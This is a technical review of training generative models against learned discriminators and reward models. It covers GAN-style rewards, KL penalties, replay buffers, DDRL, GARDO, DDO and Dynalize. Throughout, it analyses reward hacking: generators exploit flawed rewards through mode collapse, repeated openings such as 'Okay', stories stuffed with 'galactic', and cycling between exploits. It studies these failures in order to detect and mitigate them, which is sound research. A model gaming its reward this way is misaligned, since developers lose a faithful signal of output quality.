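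A developer could decide whether to add a model at a new scale by measuring how strongly its errors correlate with those of the existing models. Ordinary test data rarely contain samples that exploit the reward, so this check would need samples from a generator already fine-tuned against the ensemble, along with human ratings or another outside measure of their quality.

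## What goes wrong when the discriminators are retrained?

Adding more frozen reward models does little to correct an error they all share. Retraining a discriminator on the generator's latest samples can correct it, but the reward then depends on a second model that is still being trained. Researchers ran into the resulting problems soon after SeqGAN.

### The early language GANs

*Language GANs Falling Short* (Caccia, Larochelle and colleagues, 2018) showed that SeqGAN's apparent win over likelihood training in 2016, and several later results, depended on ignoring the variety of the generated text. One popular test drew its training data from a fixed network, so researchers could compute how probable each generated sample was under that network. A generator can do extremely well on this test by repeating one very probable sentence.

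A likelihood-trained generator can lose variety in the same way without a discriminator if its sampling temperature is lowered. It picks each token with a probability proportional to $e^{o/\alpha}$, where $o$ is the token's raw score and $\alpha$ is the temperature, so a temperature below 1 favours the most likely tokens. On the synthetic test, where lower is better, SeqGAN scored 8.74 and the best of three later GANs scored 6.91. A likelihood-trained model scored 9.40 at a temperature of 1 and 5.50 at 0.4.

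Caccia and colleagues then sampled from each model at many temperatures to compare quality at equal variety. Likelihood training beat the reinforcement-learning GANs at every level of variety, on synthetic data and on news. They had also built their own GAN from the best ideas in earlier papers and given it six times as many tuning trials as the likelihood model. Its entropy fell sharply as soon as adversarial training began. The best versions combined long pretraining with the smallest learning rate, so they had probably stayed close to the likelihood-trained model.

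A year later, de Masson d'Autume and colleagues narrowed the gap. Their GAN was slightly better than likelihood training at global consistency but worse at local consistency. The likelihood model's samples still appeared more varied by one measure.

Current systems start from much stronger models. The generator already writes fluent text, and the discriminator is often a copy of the same pretrained model, so neither has to learn the language during adversarial training. Many of the tasks also have right answers. In *Escaping the Verifier*, a small model learned to combine four numbers to make 24. It reached 54.4% accuracy with adversarial training and 40.7% with supervised fine-tuning on the same demonstrations, and a lower temperature alone is unlikely to explain a gap that large. The old objection still applies to open-ended writing. With GPT-5 as judge, poems by the paper's largest model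 beat human poems 25.0% of the time after adversarial training and 5.9% after supervised fine-tuning, but neither figure measures variety.

### A discriminator that wins too easily

If a discriminator identifies every generated sample as generated, its scores bunch together near zero. Suppose four samples score 0.001, 0.002, 0.002 and 0.003. PPO's value model learns to predict about 0.002, so the best sample's advantage is only 0.001. That is 400 times smaller than if the scores had ranged from 0.1 to 0.9. Any KL penalty then outweighs the reward and pulls the generator back towards the anchor. However, many PPO implementations rescale advantages across the batch, which restores their size. Wu and colleagues designed GAPT's gated updates to keep the discriminator from becoming this much stronger than the generator, but there is little direct evidence of how PPO behaves when it does.

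How the score is converted to a reward matters here. Raising $D$ from 0.001 to 0.01 adds 0.009 to the reward if the reward is $D$ itself, 0.07 if it is $\sqrt{D/(1-D)}$, and 2.3 if it is the logit. The logit therefore still separates samples that all look fake, but it magnifies the discriminator's errors along with the true differences.

GRPO divides by the spread of the group, so the four samples above get advantages of +1.4, 0, 0 and −1.4, however close their scores are. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) analyses this by treating each reward as a true quality $f$ plus noise with variance $\tau^2$. Noise then accounts for roughly this share of the variance in the advantages:

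$$\frac{\tau^2}{\mathrm{Var}(f)+\tau^2}$$

If true quality has a standard deviation of 0.2 and the noise has one of 0.002, noise makes up 0.01% of the variance in the rewards. If the discriminator's success shrinks the standard deviation of true quality to 0.001 while the noise stays the same, noise makes up 80%. Dividing by the spread does harm by giving a group that is 80% noise as much influence as one that is almost all signal, though it doesn't change the mix of signal and noise within either group. Without the division, the informative group would have about 90 times as much influence. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves a related result, that halving the spread of the rewards quadruples the minimum error in a prompt's gradient estimate if the noise stays the same.

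Experiments with preference rewards support this account. In *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality*, removing the division improved the quality and variety of a language model's answers. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Pref-GRPO*, blame an "illusory advantage" of this kind for reward hacking in image generators, where images from the same prompt get nearly the same score. With one reward model, the images became unnaturally dark as the score rose.

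*Pref-GRPO* replaces each image's score with the share of pairwise comparisons it wins within its group. This spreads the rewards out, but it helps only if the comparisons are more reliable than the scores. If two images are so similar that the result of the comparison is random, GRPO still turns it into a full-sized update. *Power Reinforcement Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models with Super-Linear Advantage Shaping* (2026) suggests dropping prompts whose samples score almost the same, or changing the divisor GRPO uses to normalise rewards. Neither image paper studies a retrained discriminator.

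GRPO's division by the standard deviation of a group's rewards can also distort a sum of rewards. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) describes language-model agents that got a small reward for accurate predictions on top of a rare reward for success. When every attempt in a group failed, only the small reward varied, and the division scaled that variation up to full size. Training collapsed with the division, but the small reward did little harm without it. A small realism reward added to a task reward could cause the same problem whenever all the samples fail the task. Multiplying the two rewards avoids this, because every failed sample gets zero.

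To keep the two models in balance, Damani and colleagues warm up the discriminator by training it alone for 20 steps, then update it only when its accuracy on the latest samples falls below 80%. Like *Escaping the Verifier*, they also leave out GRPO's division. *Ultra-Fast Language Generation via Discrete Diffusion Divergence Instruct* (2025) combines a similar warm-up with limits on the size of rewards and gradients, and reports that the discriminator's accuracy never saturated.

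*STORM* (2026), a paper on rewriting search queries, warns that methods that train a generator towards a distribution proportional to $e^{D(y)}$ tend to become unstable once the discriminator saturates. A likely reason is that $D$ lies between 0 and 1, so this target makes the best text at most 2.7 times as likely as the worst. If all the scores are equal, the target makes gibberish as likely as any other text.

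A discriminator can also be too weak. In *Escaping the Verifier*, the discriminator is a language model that reasons in writing, then decides which of two answers came from the expert or declares a tie. Without the written reasoning, it declared a tie every time, so the generator had nothing to learn from. Accuracy on the DeepMath mathematics problems was 35.9% without the reasoning, compared with 41.3% for the full method.

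Another version judged one answer at a time. As the generator improves, such a discriminator comes close to guessing, so each answer's reward becomes nearly random. Accuracy with this version was 36.9%. The tie option gives the discriminator an alternative to guessing. Its reward is 1 for a correct choice and 0.55 for a tie, so choosing has the higher expected reward only when the discriminator is more than 55% sure. After about 150 steps, it declared a tie around 70% of the time.

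### Cycling between exploits

Retraining the discriminator can make the generator cycle between exploits. Suppose 1% of real answers are very long, but long answers score well, so the generator learns to produce them 40% of the time. An ideal discriminator would then score them about 0.02, and the generator would learn to avoid them. If it stops producing them altogether, they occur only in the real data, and a discriminator trained on the latest samples should score them close to 1. The reward then favours long answers again. The discriminator may also forget earlier exploits that never occur in real data and stop penalising them, which makes the cycling worse.

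A replay buffer, which stores old samples, breaks the cycle. If half of the fakes come from the period when 40% of answers were long, long answers make up 20% of the fakes and score only 0.05, even after the generator has stopped producing them. But the generator can't return to the correct 1% until the old samples lose their influence.

Damani and colleagues store a random subset of everything that has passed the tests so far, so a short-lived exploit is rare in it. A trick that appeared in every answer for 30 of 1,000 steps makes up only 3% of that subset.

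*Escaping the Verifier* provides the clearest evidence from reinforcement-learning fine-tuning. Normally, half of the discriminator's comparisons include old answers. Without them, its reward swung widely after about 300 steps, and it eventually rated every comparison a tie. The generator's accuracy on DeepMath was 35.4%, which is 5.9 points lower than with old answers and about the same as after supervised fine-tuning (35.7%). The drop is a little over twice its sampling error. It may understate the damage, because the paper reports each run's best checkpoint on validation data, which may come before the final collapse. The paper attributes the swings to the generator cycling through a fixed set of tricks, but it infers this from the shape of the reward curve rather than from a record of the tricks.

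The buffer didn't stabilise training on every task. When the full method trained a model to write poems, both rewards and the validation score still oscillated, although the validation score rose overall.

Slower updates and gradient penalties also help, as a toy example shows. Every real sample is the number 0, the generator always outputs a number $g$, and the discriminator scores a sample $y$ as $d\,y$. The discriminator tries to lower the generated sample's score, $d\,g$, and the generator tries to raise it. With a step size of $\eta$, each round of training changes both:

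$$g \leftarrow g + \eta\, d, \qquad d \leftarrow d - \eta\, g$$

The solution is $g = d = 0$. But each round multiplies $g^2 + d^2$ by $1+\eta^2$, so the two models gradually spiral away from it. A smaller step size $\eta$ slows the spiral but doesn't reverse it. At $\eta = 0.1$, their distance from the solution grows about 145-fold in 1,000 rounds, and at $\eta = 0.01$, it grows by 65% in 10,000 rounds.

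A gradient penalty increases the discriminator's loss when its scores change sharply in response to small changes in the input. In the toy example the steepness is $d$, and a penalty of $\tfrac{\gamma}{2}d^2$ changes the discriminator's update to $d \leftarrow d - \eta(g + \gamma d)$. The models now spiral inwards if $\gamma$ lies between $\eta$ and 2. With $\gamma = 1$ and $\eta = 0.1$, the distance shrinks by about 5% per round.

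Gradient penalties have less evidence behind them than buffers do in reinforcement-learning fine-tuning. Beltran-Velez and colleagues needed one to prevent collapse at a small $\beta$, but their discriminator was frozen. Text is also made of discrete tokens, so the penalty has to apply to the vectors that represent them. Neither Damani and colleagues nor *Escaping the Verifier* lists a gradient penalty among the stabilising techniques used. Damani and colleagues write that engineering effort reduced the instability but did not eliminate it.

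Rewarding smaller parts of an output may make the problem worse. *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a trade-off between stable training and fine-grained rewards, with mode collapse when the discriminator rewards individual tokens. It suggests that future work try a Wasserstein objective, which limits how steeply the score can change. If the same trade-off holds for windows of music or patches of an image, adding scores for these small parts to a co-trained reward could make training less stable.

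In some cases, there is no equilibrium between a single generator and a single discriminator. Arora, Ge and colleagues (2017), in *Generalization and Equilibrium in Generative Adversarial Nets (GANs)*, compare this to rock, paper, scissors, where every fixed choice loses to another. Because a player can avoid this problem by mixing choices, they trained five generators and five discriminators together on small images. The mixture scored 7.72 on the Inception Score, which measures image quality and variety, compared with 7.16 for a single pair and 7.34 for a single pair with five times as many parameters. This is some evidence that ensembles of co-trained discriminators can help, but the generators were also an ensemble, so the improvement may not be due to the discriminators alone.

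### Too little capacity, or too much

A discriminator of limited size can miss a lack of variety. Arora and colleagues measure how well the best discriminator in a class $\mathcal{F}$ can tell the data $p$ from the generator's output $\pi$:

$$d_{\mathcal{F}}(p,\pi) = \max_{D\in\mathcal{F}} \big|\mathbb{E}_{p}[D(y)] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[D(y)]\big|$$

Suppose the generator outputs only $m$ samples drawn from the real data, each equally often. If the discriminators have $n$ parameters and $m$ is at least about $n/\varepsilon^2$, ignoring a constant and a logarithmic factor, this distance is almost certainly at most $\varepsilon$.

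The proof uses the fact that any single discriminator's average score over enough random samples is close to its average over all the data. A network with $n$ parameters can represent only a limited number of meaningfully different discriminators, so one large enough sample gives accurate averages for all of them. Giving the discriminator more real data doesn't help, because the limit comes from its size.

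The result is less worrying for large networks. With a million parameters and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the formula gives at least 100 million samples, so it doesn't imply that such a discriminator would overlook a generator that produces only ten songs.

A small discriminator, however, can miss a lack of variety even after it is refitted. The logistic regression that Wiliński and colleagues refitted during chatbot training used only 44 numbers per answer, including squares and products. A basic result in geometry guarantees that some weighted mixture of at most 45 expert answers has the same 44 averages as the full set of expert answers. If the generator's answers had only those feature combinations, in the right proportions, the refitted discriminator would output 0.5 for every answer.

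*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) concludes that a small distance can mean either that the generator matches the data or that the discriminators are too weak to detect the difference.

A very large discriminator has the opposite weakness. With unlimited capacity, it could memorise the real training examples and score everything else 0, including new real samples. Good and bad outputs would then get the same low score, and the generator could raise its score only by copying the training set. *Improving Generalization and Stability of Generative Adversarial Networks* (2019) measures this problem as the gap between a discriminator's performance on training data and on held-out data. Direct evidence from reinforcement-learning fine-tuning is scarce. Wu and colleagues only suspected memorisation when GAPT did worse with a discriminator that also received the melody.

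A discriminator can also tell real samples from generated ones by an irrelevant difference in how people prepared them. If the real images are JPEGs and the generated ones aren't, it can rely on compression artefacts, and the generator will learn to imitate them. Giving the discriminator more capacity, or more data with the same flaw, doesn't solve this.

The best remedy is to remove the difference between generated and human examples before training. In the bug-fixing experiment by Damani and colleagues, the generator wrote out its reasoning before the code, but the human examples contained only code. The researchers removed the reasoning from the discriminator's input because its presence alone would have revealed which answers were generated.

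### Settling on a shared shortcut

In joint drift, the generator and discriminator reach a point where training no longer changes the output, although it isn't what the developer wanted. In their April 2026 survey of reward hacking, Wang, Tian and colleagues warn that if the two adapt too closely to each other without "external grounding", training can collapse into shared shortcuts. Their main example is URPO, in which one model produces answers and also learns to rate them. Its self-generated rewards often failed to produce a reliable judge without human preference data.

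*Co-RL* (2026) shows a similar failure in models that learn mathematics from their own answers. In one method, the model treats its most common answer to a problem as correct. When that answer was wrong, training made it more common, and accuracy eventually collapsed. *Co-RL* has two different models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, supply each other's rewards. Both remained stable and finished about 22 percentage points higher on a mathematics benchmark. The two models could still share a mistake, but neither can directly reinforce its own.

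None of these examples involves a discriminator that keeps training on real data, and such training is a form of external grounding. The usual adversarial setup also doesn't reward the discriminator when the generator succeeds. The survey recommends this kind of competition to protect against joint drift.

The tie option in *Escaping the Verifier* weakens the competition between the discriminator and the generator. Their rewards add up to 1 when the discriminator chooses an answer, but in the mathematics experiments a tie gave the discriminator 0.55 and the generator 0.6, for a total of 1.15. An unreliable discriminator therefore does better by always declaring a tie, which gives the generator the same reward whatever it writes. This happened in the run without old answers. The failure resembles joint drift, but the ties stopped the generator from learning and didn't reward any particular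 shortcut.

None of these studies documents the full failure, in which the generator and a discriminator that keeps training on real data settle on clearly bad output. The refitted discriminator of Wiliński and colleagues comes closer in one respect, because it failed to detect the generator's drift away from the expert answers even though those answers stayed in its training data throughout. But that drift caused no visible loss of quality.

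## What else keeps the generator close to the real data?

Retraining a discriminator keeps the reward tied to real data but makes training less stable. Developers can also constrain a generator without training a separate discriminator. Some of these methods use real data, while others only keep the generator close to its starting model, so it tends to retain that model's faults.

### What the KL penalty limits

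The KL penalty is zero when the generator matches the anchor, so at the optimum the penalty can't exceed the reward gained by moving away. If the reward runs from 0 to 1, the KL divergence is therefore at most $1/\beta$, or 25 at $\beta = 0.04$. This limit is loose enough to allow collapse. If the generator collapsed to a single output that the anchor produces once in a million samples, the divergence would be $\log 1{,}000{,}000$, or about 13.8, and the penalty would be 0.55. Collapse would still improve the objective if it raised the reward by more than 0.55.

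The penalty also preserves the anchor's faults. As *GARDO* points out, two images with the same reward keep the proportions they had under the anchor, so a good image that the anchor rarely produces stays rare. In one of its experiments, Stable Diffusion 3.5 learned to draw a requested number of objects, from one to nine. Accuracy rose from 28% to 77% without a KL penalty, but only to 41% with a penalty weight of 0.04. On requests for ten objects, which were not in the training data, accuracy was 28% without the penalty and 9% with it. Mao and colleagues also found that a KL penalty prevented most of the gain in PickScore.

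### Rare outputs with enormous rewards

A small KL divergence from the anchor doesn't always make a reward safe to optimise. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) study rewards with heavy-tailed errors, meaning that very large errors become rare more slowly than exponentially. They prove that a generator can then reach an arbitrarily high average reward while its KL divergence from the anchor stays arbitrarily small.

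For example, suppose the chance that the reward overrates an output by more than $t$ points is $1/t^3$. Errors above a million points then occur in one output in $10^{18}$. If the generator produces such outputs once in 100,000 samples and otherwise behaves like the anchor, its average reward rises by at least 10 points. The KL divergence is only about 0.0003, and the average true quality hardly changes, because the change affects so few samples.

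Kwa and colleagues prove that weakening the penalty raises true quality without limit if the errors have light tails and are independent of true quality, and true quality has no upper bound. The rewards from two open preference models they tested looked light-tailed. An automated search for high-scoring text found a sequence that, if it appeared in 1% of answers, would raise the average reward by less than 0.03, at a KL divergence of about 13. Kwa and colleagues therefore think the over-optimisation that Gao and colleagues measured comes from errors that depend on true quality, not from heavy tails.

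Using a discriminator's probability as the reward prevents the heavy-tailed failure, because the probability never exceeds 1. At a KL divergence of 0.0003, fine-tuning can raise the average reward by at most about 0.01. But a bounded reward can still be over-optimised at larger divergences. At $\beta = 0.04$, if all other songs score 0.5, about 17% of songs would end with the one-in-a-million burst of noise from the earlier example.

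An ideal discriminator's logits can't have a heavy upper tail under the starting model, even though they have no upper bound. Each logit is the logarithm of a density ratio that averages 1 over the starting model's samples, so at most one sample in $k$ can have a ratio above $k$. A logit above 10 therefore occurs in at most one sample in about 22,000, and this limit shrinks exponentially as the logit rises. The limit may not hold for a real discriminator, which makes errors, and a reward that uses the density ratio itself instead of its logarithm can still have a heavy tail.

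Clipping the logit removes the unlimited rewards, but all samples above the cap then get the same reward. The blog post *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty* instead suggests limiting how much more likely any action can become relative to the anchor. An output that starts with a probability of one in $10^{18}$ would then stay extremely rare, whatever its reward.

### The forward and reverse divergences

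The usual penalty is the reverse KL divergence, which averages over the generator's samples. The forward divergence averages over the data instead:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,\pi) = \sum_y p(y)\log\frac{p(y)}{\pi(y)} \qquad\qquad D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,p) = \sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{p(y)}$$

Suppose an outcome makes up 20% of the data, but the generator gives it a probability of only 0.001. The outcome then adds $0.2\log 200 \approx 1.06$ to the forward divergence and −0.005 to the reverse one. If the generator dropped the outcome and kept the others in proportion, the forward divergence would become infinite, while the reverse divergence would be only 0.22. The forward divergence therefore discourages mode collapse much more strongly.

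The forward divergence is also easier to minimise using real data, because it requires only real samples and the generator's own probabilities. Minimising it amounts to the likelihood training used in pretraining. Calculating the reverse divergence requires knowing how probable each generated sample is under the data distribution, which is what a discriminator tries to estimate.

The drawback is that a generator with limited capacity may spread its probability too widely in order to cover every real example (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2025, *Direct Discriminative Optimization*). This can make its images blurry.

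### Continuing to train on real videos

Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Data-regularized Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models at Scale*, use the forward divergence to restrain video generators. Their method, DDRL, is meant to address a weakness in how the reverse penalty is calculated for image and video generators. That penalty compares the generator with the starting model on the generator's own partly denoised samples. As fine-tuning proceeds, these samples become unlike anything in the starting model's training data, so its predictions for them become unreliable. With the reverse penalty at a fairly large KL weight of 0.1, the divergence levelled off, but the videos still developed noisy textures later.

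DDRL replaces this penalty with the ordinary diffusion loss. At each training step, the generator produces eight videos for a prompt and learns from their rewards. It also learns to predict the noise that the algorithm has added to a video from a dataset. In theory, the optimum is

$$\pi^*(y) \propto p(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

where $p$ is the distribution of that dataset. If the videos are real, the generator is tied to real data, though a large reward can still move it far away.

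However, this result requires a transformation of the reward that Ye, Zheng and colleagues leave out of the practical algorithm. Without it, the forward divergence gives weaker protection, because it penalises missing data but doesn't directly penalise adding bad samples. Suppose an exploit never occurs in the data and has a reward of 1, while everything else has a reward of 0. Giving the exploit 99% of the output would add $\log 100$, or 4.6, to the divergence. At $\beta = 0.01$ it would also add 99 to the scaled reward, so the exploit would still raise the overall objective. The practical algorithm also rescales rewards, so these numbers are only a guide.

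The experiments used more than a million GPU hours and included two versions of NVIDIA's Cosmos2.5 video model, with 2 and 14 billion parameters. Fifteen researchers cast about 9,600 votes on pairs of videos without knowing which method had made each one. The table shows the results for videos generated from text, with VideoAlign, a learned model of video quality, as the reward. DDRL's lead is the percentage of comparisons it won minus the percentage it lost.

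| Method | Reward, 2B model | DDRL's lead, 2B model | Reward, 14B model | DDRL's lead, 14B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 0.408 | 22.9 | 0.359 | 8.4 |
| DanceGRPO (no KL penalty) | 0.715 | 10.5 | 0.494 | 4.9 |
| Flow-GRPO (reverse KL penalty) | 0.408 | 6.7 | 0.476 | 6.7 |
| DDRL | 0.604 | – | 0.555 | – |

Voters preferred DDRL in all 24 comparisons, which covered both models, two rewards, and videos generated from text or from an image. With at most about 400 votes per comparison, some of the smaller leads could be due to chance, but the overall pattern is convincing. DDRL also improved all three parts of the VideoAlign score for the smaller model, while DanceGRPO raised the total but worsened fit to the prompt.

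The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the divergence's direction, because Flow-GRPO trained with half as many denoising steps and used a different sampling aid. *Forward KL Regularized Preference Optimization for Aligning Diffusion Policies* (2024) compared the two directions more directly in robot control, and the forward penalty worked better there too. *World Simulation with Video Foundation Models for Physical AI* (2025) reports that NVIDIA adopted the diffusion-loss penalty for Cosmos-Predict2.5.

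Some of the benefit may not require real data. For a task that rewarded legible text, Ye, Zheng and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 with DDRL on images made by the starting model. Text accuracy rose from 0.566 to 0.823. Flow-GRPO reached 0.845, but voters preferred DDRL's images by 22 percentage points. This version of DDRL is tied only to the starting model, so its advantage probably comes from calculating the penalty on ordinary samples instead of the strange ones produced during fine-tuning.

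Real data did help in another experiment, where they skipped supervised fine-tuning and applied DDRL directly to the pretrained model, using the same high-quality videos. The reward and diffusion loss were about as good as when they fine-tuned first. The penalty evidently trained the generator on the new data as well as restraining it.

### A penalty for suspicious samples

*GARDO* reduces the drawbacks of the KL penalty by applying it only to images whose reward looks unreliable. It measures what share of the batch each image outscores on the task reward and on two other reward models, one for aesthetics and one for human preference. The uncertainty score is the task-reward share minus the average of the other two, so an image that outscores 95% of the batch on the task reward but only 20% and 30% on the others gets $0.95 - 0.25 = 0.70$. The penalty applies only to the roughly 10% of images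 with the highest uncertainty scores.

*GARDO* also replaces the anchor with the current generator whenever the KL divergence passes a threshold, or after a set number of steps. Finally, it encourages variety by multiplying an image's advantage by the distance to its nearest neighbour among the images made for the same prompt, measured in the features of DINOv3, a vision model. It does this only when the advantage is positive, so bad images get no credit for being unusual.

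The table shows results for Stable Diffusion 3.5 with text accuracy or GenEval as the task reward. HPSv3 is a model of human preference that was not used in training.

| Task reward | Method | Task score | HPSv3 | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text accuracy | Before fine-tuning | 0.58 | 9.70 | 21.84 |
| Text accuracy | GRPO without KL penalty | 0.93 | 8.11 | 18.15 |
| Text accuracy | GRPO with uniform KL penalty | 0.86 | 9.89 | 21.32 |
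| Text accuracy | *GARDO* | 0.92 | 9.75 | 21.60 |
| GenEval | Before fine-tuning | 0.63 | 9.70 | 21.84 |
| GenEval | GRPO without KL penalty | 0.95 | 6.73 | 15.60 |
| GenEval | GRPO with uniform KL penalty | 0.81 | 10.17 | 21.73 |
| GenEval | *GARDO* without diversity reward | 0.95 | 8.61 | 19.98 |
| GenEval | *GARDO* | 0.95 | 9.27 | 24.95 |

*GARDO* almost matched the task scores of unrestrained training and did much less damage on other measures. But on GenEval, its HPSv3 score fell below the starting model's, while the uniform penalty raised HPSv3 above that level. *GARDO* also increased diversity, but this is less impressive because the training reward included a similar measure of distance between images.

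*GARDO* does not tie the generator directly to real data, and each reset weakens the tie to the starting model. If training reached its optimum between resets under a uniform penalty, ten rounds would have the same effect as one round with a tenth of the KL weight. When the text-accuracy run continued from 600 to 1,400 steps, the task score rose to 0.96, while HPSv3 fell to 9.51 and diversity to 21.03. The selective penalty depends on the other two reward models, so it can miss an exploit that they also rate highly.

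### Rewarding a whole set of samples

To discourage repetition, which a reward for single images misses, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Visual Generative Models via Distribution-wise Rewards*, reward whole sets of images for matching real ones. Their reward is the negative of FID, which compares the mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$ of image features from an Inception network:

$$\mathrm{FID} = \|\mu_r-\mu_g\|^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\big(\Sigma_r+\Sigma_g-2(\Sigma_r\Sigma_g)^{1/2}\big)$$

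The subscripts stand for real and generated images. With a single feature, this is the squared difference in means plus the squared difference in standard deviations. A generator that produced only one typical image could match the mean, but the second term would penalise it for having no spread.

Li, Xu and colleagues avoid calculating FID on 50,000 new images for each update, which would take too much compute, and they couldn't tell from a single score which images had helped. They instead start with 5,000 generated images and replace 50 of them with new ones from the same classes. All 50 share a reward based on the FID of the altered set. They compare many replacements, train on the best quarter, and regenerate the full set every 10 steps.

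Fine-tuning the image generator SiT on FID for 450 steps improved its FID from 8.30 to 5.77. Fine-tuning the same generator on ImageReward, which scores images individually, worsened FID to 34.26 and produced repetitive images with rainbow patterns. This shows that rewarding images individually can severely reduce variety, but comparing the two results by FID is biased because only the first generator was trained on it.

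FID can be exploited too. Suppose a feature of real images follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A generator that produces only the values −1 and +1 for this feature, equally often, matches that mean and standard deviation, so the feature adds nothing to its FID. FID also measures only what the Inception features capture. A generator that copied the real images would get a perfect score.

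Some evidence suggests that SiT's improvement was not just an exploit. Distance from real images in DINOv2's features, which were not part of the reward, fell 28%, from 230.39 to 164.88, while FID fell 30%. But Li, Xu and colleagues report no human ratings. Training also requires a sampler that adds random noise at each step, and the generator showed almost no improvement when they switched to the faster sampler without added noise.

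A second experiment avoided this mismatch by using the reward only to choose how to average eight saved versions of a generator called EDM2. FID improved from 3.74 to 3.52 for the smallest model. Adjusting only eight averaging weights also leaves much less room to learn an exploit.

Set-level comparisons can also use the pretrained model's outputs in place of real data. *Distribution-Based Regularization for Reward Fine-Tuning Diffusion and Flow Models* (2026) notes that most penalties for these models restrict the sampling process instead of the distribution of finished outputs. It adds a penalty for moving away from the pretrained model's distribution, which again keeps the generator close to the starting model.

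### A discriminator made from the generator

In Direct Discriminative Optimization (DDO), the generator's own probabilities supply the discriminator. Zheng and colleagues freeze a copy of the starting model, $q$, and define

$$D_\theta(y) = \sigma\!\left(\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{q(y)}\right) = \frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{\pi_\theta(y)+q(y)}$$

They then train $D_\theta$ to distinguish real images from the frozen copy's images, using the standard discriminator loss. Training can improve this discriminator only by changing the generator's probabilities. With unlimited capacity, the loss is lowest when $\pi_\theta$ equals the data distribution. In the earlier example of song endings, the best discriminator scores ending C 0.67, which requires the generator to raise the probability of C from 10% to the correct 20%.

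DDO therefore ties the generator to real data without a second network or a reward that the generator can exploit by exploring. But it can still overshoot. The log-probability of an image can run into the thousands, which would push the discriminator's output to 0 or 1, so Zheng and colleagues multiply the log-ratio by a constant $\beta$. For $\beta$ below 1 and a suitable weighting of the loss, the optimum overshoots to $p^{1/\beta}q^{1-1/\beta}$, as it does for a generator trained against a frozen discriminator with the logit as the reward.

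The method improved several strong image generators. FID fell from 1.79 to 1.30 on CIFAR-10's small images, and from 1.96 to 1.26 on ImageNet at 512 × 512 pixels. Each round of fine-tuning made less than 1% as many passes through the data as pretraining. Zheng and colleagues tuned the constants for the best results, so some of the improvement may come from choosing settings that suit FID.

DDO needs a model that can calculate or approximate the probability of a given sample. This is easy for generators that produce one token at a time, but diffusion models need several passes through the network to do it. *Few-Step Diffusion Language Models via Trajectory Self-Distillation* (2026) has since applied DDO to text diffusion models. On its own, DDO only trains a generator to match data, so it can't replace a task reward such as passing a test.

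### Penalties written during training

Hand-written penalties, like those in ReaLchords, cover only the exploits that developers already know about. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026) introduces Dynalize, a method in which a language model writes new penalties as exploits appear.

Every five training steps, the language model GLM 5.2 reads 32 of the generator's answers along with their scores from a preference reward model. It looks for undesirable habits that the reward seems to encourage and proposes at most one new penalty. A smaller language model then checks every new answer against the current list, and the reward becomes

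$$r(x,y) = r_{\text{RM}}(x,y) - 0.5 \times (\text{number of penalties triggered})$$

The method drops a penalty once none of the sampled answers trigger it. GLM 5.2 reads many answers together, so it can also detect repetition across them.

Baldo and colleagues tested this by training a language model on counselling conversations and short stories for 200 steps. With the reward model alone, the share of counselling replies that began with "Okay" grew from almost zero to about 60%, and almost every story ended up containing the word "galactic", whatever the prompt.

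| Task | Reward | Best benchmark score | Final benchmark score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counselling | Reward model alone | 3.69 | 3.37 |
| Counselling | With Dynalize | 3.92 | 3.80 |
| Stories | Reward model alone | 58.9 | 54.8 |
| Stories | With Dynalize | 62.1 | 60.5 |

The final scores are still below the best ones, so Dynalize reduced the decline without eliminating it. GLM 5.2 also judged the counselling benchmark in the table, so its scores could have favoured answers that avoided its own penalties. However, the final gap was slightly wider with Kimi K3 as the judge (4.06, compared with 3.54 under GLM 5.2).

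Baldo and colleagues also tried to correct the reward model by retraining it with about 15,000 additional pairs of answers. In each pair, the preferred answer triggered none of the penalties and the rejected answer triggered at least one. When they restarted fine-tuning, the benchmark score again rose and then fell while the reward kept increasing, and most of the exploits were new.

Dynalize doesn't tie the generator to real data. It relies on a language model, GLM 5.2, to judge which habits are undesirable, and it can penalise a habit only after it has appeared in several answers. A habit can return after its penalty is dropped, and GLM 5.2 then has to find it again.

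## How can one tell that a generator is exploiting its discriminators?

Even with any of these restraints, a developer still has to check whether the generator is exploiting its reward, and the reward can't be used alone to tell. It rises when the samples improve, but also when the generator exploits a flaw in a frozen discriminator or when a co-trained discriminator falls behind. GAPT's discriminator stayed fixed for most of the run, so the realism reward could rise between updates without any improvement in the chords.

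Comparing the discriminator's average scores for generated and real samples helps a little. In the toy example of three song endings, the frozen discriminator gives real songs an average score of 0.51 and the starting model's songs 0.49. After over-optimisation at $\beta = 0.25$, when 73% of songs end in C, the generator's average is 0.62. A generator that matched the data would average 0.51, so a higher score is a warning. Mao and colleagues used this signal to decide when to retrain PickScore. The very low AUC in the chatbot experiments of Wiliński and colleagues is a similar sign, since it means that generated samples usually scored above real ones. However, equal averages are only weak evidence that the generator matches the data, because a generator that ended 74% of its songs in A, 26% in C and none in B would also average 0.51.

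The discriminator's accuracy during training is ambiguous too, because 50% can mean that the samples match the data or that the discriminator is weak. The accuracy also depends on when it is measured. Wu and colleagues logged an average over eight gradient updates, which they note gives higher values than measuring before each update would.

### A fresh discriminator

A better check is to train a new discriminator on the final generator's samples. This is the classifier two-sample test, which Lopez-Paz and Oquab analysed in *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests* (2016). The tester mixes equal numbers of generated samples and real samples held out from training, trains a classifier on one portion, and measures its accuracy on the rest. If the two distributions are identical, the accuracy on $n$ test samples is roughly normal with mean 1/2 and variance $1/(4n)$. With 1,000 test samples, an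 accuracy above 52.6% would then occur by chance about 5% of the time.

In the song example, the best possible classifier distinguishes real songs from generated ones with 55% accuracy for the starting model and 77% for the over-optimised generator. Fine-tuning raised the frozen discriminator's score but made the generated songs easier to tell from real ones.

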